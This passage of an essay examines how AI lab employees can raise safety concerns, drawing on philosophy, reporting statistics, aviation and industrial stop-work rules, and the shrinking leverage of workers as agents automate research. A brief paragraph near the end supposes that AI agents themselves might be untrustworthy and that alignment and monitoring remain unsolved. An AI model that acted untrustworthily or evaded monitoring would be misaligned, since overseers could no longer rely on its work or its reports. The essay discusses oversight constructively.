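Insiders usually know about a danger first. Of the 1,921 workplace fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied for its 2024 report, tips exposed 43 percent and external auditors found 3 percent. Just over half the tips came from employees. These figures cover only detected frauds, but they suggest that even in accounting, where inspectors have had a century of practice, detection depends heavily on people who decide to speak up.

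Frontier AI has fewer inspectors and less practice. According to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), New York's city council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in October 2026, and none of them could say how big the risk was. Former insiders, including Coxon, were more forthcoming. A former OpenAI researcher said safety fixes might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". The council learned from this what to ask about next, though it still had no measurement of the risk.

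Employees also influence what the rules say. A former OpenAI safety researcher recalls that the first draft of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model in the most dangerous category. A senior executive asked whether staff might sometimes want to release one. Several people objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. Most or all of the objectors have since left, so the company may have fewer people willing to object if it wants to weaken the promise.

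Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, defended individual responsibility in "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964). She was answering defendants who said they had been mere cogs and that anyone else in their place would have done the same. Arendt agreed that this can fairly describe how a system works, but she argued that a court tries a person and can ask why he became a cog and remained one. She also argued that adults support a government rather than obey it as children obey their parents, and that if enough of them withdrew their support, the government would be helpless even without a rebellion.

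Arendt distrusted the excuse that someone had stayed in his post to prevent something worse. She wrote that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. This could serve as a warning to staff who believe that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless one does. They may be right, but they should still be able to say what is bad about their own company's work.

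Ruth's situation is nothing like a Nazi official's. Arendt was writing about regimes that had destroyed every institution through which people could object. She accepted powerlessness as an excuse for doing nothing political, and the people she admired refused to take part mainly because they couldn't have lived with themselves otherwise. Ruth can vote, lobby a legislator or organise her colleagues, so if she only refuses to take part, she has done less than she could.

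### A race that nobody chose

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought blame was poorly suited to harms that result from many people behaving normally. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to get to work, finds a flat, and then learns she needs three months' rent as a deposit. She and her children may become homeless, although every landlord and agent has treated her decently and obeyed the law.

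Young called this structural injustice. She argued that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce it shares a forward-looking responsibility to change them. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, mostly through politics. The AI race has a similar structure. An engineer wants interesting work, an investor wants a return and a chief executive fears losing to a rival, and together they produce a pace of development that many of them think is reckless.

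Young judged how much to expect of a person by that person's power over the process, how much they benefit from it, how much they stand to gain from changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. A senior researcher at a frontier developer scores highly on all four. Ruth has less power, but she earns a good salary, would die in the same catastrophe and knows hundreds of colleagues. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has very little power and no obvious group to join.

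The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, objected to Young's reluctance to blame people. Suppose Ruth has a responsibility to join others in demanding better rules, and ten years later she has done nothing. Nussbaum thought it made little sense to keep telling Ruth what she should do in the future without ever saying that she had failed to do it. This seems right, and it means that structural explanations excuse individuals only for a time.

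In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens asks whom to hold responsible when a complex organisation does harm. Authorities can punish the organisation, or its leaders, who may truthfully say they didn't know. They can blame every member equally, which is unfair to anyone who objected. Or they can judge each person by what that person did, which is difficult when many people contributed to the harm (the "problem of many hands").

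Bovens thought the individual approach was the most promising, because it gives people a reason to act before the harm happens. He also thought it would be neither fair nor effective unless employers and the law gave employees room to act, for instance by protecting those who speak up. In Ruth's case, that would mean her company could not dismiss her for speaking up.

### If twenty people know

Stopping a hazard depends both on employees reporting it and on managers acting on the report. Suppose 20 people at a frontier developer know of a hazard, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If managers act on 10 percent of the hazards they hear about, they stop this one about 6 percent of the time.

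| Chance that each person reports | Chance that managers act | Chance that they stop the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 0% | Any | 0% |

Doubling everyone's willingness to report the hazard raises the chance of stopping it from 6 to 9 percent. Increasing it further hardly helps, because someone is already likely to report the hazard and managers still ignore nine reports in ten. If managers acted on half of reports instead, the chance would be 32 percent even with no change in willingness to report, though they would still depend on someone reporting the hazard.

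The advantage of better managers depends partly on the assumption that managers who ignore one report would also ignore ten. If each report instead had a separate 10 percent chance of making them act, the starting figure would be 9.5 percent, and doubling either courage or the managers' response would raise it to 18 percent. Individual courage therefore matters more in a company where repeated complaints wear managers down.

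The calculation also assumes that the 20 people decide independently, but people often stay silent together. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. If five real people each had a 31 percent chance of helping, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one would help, so the victim would be no better off with five listeners than with one.

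Real bystanders may do better. In security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, somebody intervened about nine times out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a flaw in a safety test is less obvious than a street fight and easier to explain away. Twenty colleagues may also have the same boss, the same deadline and the same hope that their stock will be valuable. If they were so alike that either all of them reported the hazard or none did, the chance of a report would fall from 64 to 5 percent, and managers would stop the hazard once in 200 times.

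How managers respond also affects who reports. An engineer who has seen three colleagues' reports ignored probably won't write a fourth, while a visible success may encourage others. Better management can therefore raise both numbers, as in the table's 44 percent. It is harder for employees to change how managers respond, because even brave employees can't force a manager to listen.

Managers also can't tell in advance which reports describe a real hazard. If they stopped work for half of all reports, they might lose weeks to false alarms, so a company needs a quick way to investigate before it decides whether to stop. Even if one company does stop, a rival may have the same hazard and no one who reports it. Improvements inside a single developer can't solve this problem, which is part of the case that individual conscience is a distraction. Only a rule that covers all developers can.

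### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has the best-known institution for collecting reports of this sort. In December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

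The FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. Analysts may phone for details, then remove everything that identifies the reporter and issue alerts about urgent dangers. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. People who report honest mistakes are also protected from penalties, which gives them a selfish reason to report as well as a moral one.

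Flying has become far safer since 1976, but so many other things improved that nobody can say how much the reports contributed. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. And they achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there for years. After the collision, investigators found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come too close, using data the FAA already had. In the calculation, the chance of a report was close to 100 percent, but the response was close to zero.

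A similar system for AI could warn other developers about shortcuts like Ruth's, but it would be harder to keep her anonymous. There are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier developers, and a report about an unusual training method might identify the company and even the team. Developers would also fear giving away trade secrets. The body running the system would need to publish general lessons and keep most details private, so outsiders would have to trust its judgment.

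### The right to stop work

At Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's section, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone first, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

The Piper Alpha fire showed the offshore oil industry the value of letting people on site stop dangerous work without waiting for permission. The platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, partly because their managers were reluctant to shut down without permission from shore. Since 2013, American rules have required offshore operators to give every worker the authority to stop a job that poses an imminent danger.

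A right to stop work is of little use if people are afraid to exercise it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that right in April 2010, when the crew got worrying results from a pressure test, explained them away and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people. In a survey a few weeks earlier, only about half the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisals. Car factories also differ in how willing workers are to stop the assembly line. By one widely repeated count, workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord to do so about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week.

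Ruth can already pause a training run, but a colleague can restart it minutes later. Under a stop-work rule, she could pause it for a listed reason, such as missing safety records, and only a named person outside her team could restart it, after giving a written answer. If the run costs $300 million and lasts 100 days, each hour of delay costs about $125,000. Twenty false alarms of an hour each would cost $2.5 million, less than 1 percent of the total. The rule would suit faults that somebody can check quickly, but would work badly for a general fear that the next model will be too capable, which no one can settle in an hour.

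### A separate route to the top

Some warnings need to be heard by someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its engineering and safety specialists a chain of command separate from the managers who ran each programme. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, used that independence in June 2006, when they voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons but overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery flew safely.

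The safe flight doesn't show who was right. But Griffin knew about the objection, unlike the launch officials for Challenger, and everyone knew who had made the decision, which is about as much as a separate channel can guarantee.

AI companies have built parts of such a system. Anthropic's safety policy lets staff report breaches of it anonymously. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a board committee that can delay a release. It also has an internal safety advisory group, but under the original version of its safety framework the chief executive could overrule it. California's SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to give the employees it protects an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief senior executives and directors on the reports every quarter.

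No developer seems to publish how many concerns its staff raise or what it does about them, so outsiders can't estimate either of the probabilities in the calculation. Public reporting of incidents is incomplete too. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for disclosing serious AI incidents, though it was working on one.

### Do AI workers still have leverage?

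Managers are more likely to listen to people they can't replace. The best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi, and some use this leverage to argue openly with their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favoured AI companies after researchers criticised it. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

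OpenAI says its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives had other reasons to change course, because the public had turned against AI and some regulation had begun to look inevitable. So the researchers may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. But a source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company, which suggests they had some influence.

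Most technology workers are in a weaker position than a researcher with a nine-figure offer, and Ruth is closer to these workers. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the labour organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine say workers began losing leverage in 2022, when interest rates rose and employers began to cut jobs, including AI ethics teams. Before then, an engineer who felt mistreated could find another job within weeks. Technology workers also often don't know what gives them leverage. The New York Times' technology staff held a well-organised strike on election day but failed to disrupt the newspaper. Tan and Redwine recommend starting with small fights over specific grievances to find out what managers can't do without. They see new organising, mostly about AI.

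AI could weaken both groups. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and much less often at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent). This could weaken Ruth's position in particular, because her job is to keep training runs going.

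People still choose the tasks and judge the results, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI could lose 46 percent of its researchers without much effect. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

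Partial automation might increase the leverage of the people who remain. In his 1993 O-ring theory, the economist Michael Kremer argued that if one bad step ruins a product, each step matters more when the others go well. In a project with ten steps, each 90 percent reliable, improving one step to 99 percent raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. If machines have already made the other nine steps 99 percent reliable, the same improvement adds about 8 points. A researcher who does the one step AI agents can't do may therefore be more valuable in 2027 than in 2024.

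This advantage lasts only until agents can do her step too. In the earlier example, losing 200 people from a team of 2,000 delayed a two-year project by 81 days. If agents do half the work but can't do the other half, the delay is still 81 days. If they do half the work but are able to do any of it, the delay falls to 38 days, and if they do nine tenths, it falls to about a week. Nobody knows how quickly a company would move between these cases, but with success rates doubling or more in seven months, an engineer shouldn't count on having the same bargaining power in two years.

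Automation would also leave fewer witnesses. If five people know about a hazard instead of 20, and each still has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report falls from 64 to 23 percent. Developers could instruct AI agents to report hazards, and an agent might do so more reliably than Ruth because it has no mortgage or shares. But the hazard might be that the agents can't be trusted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

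So employees who want safer AI have a reason to use their leverage soon, and to seek protections that will outlast it. A threat to resign works only while the company needs the person making it. A law requiring outside inspectors, or a contract giving engineers the right to stop a run, could still protect people after agents have taken over most of Ruth's job, as long as someone still has the job of enforcing it.
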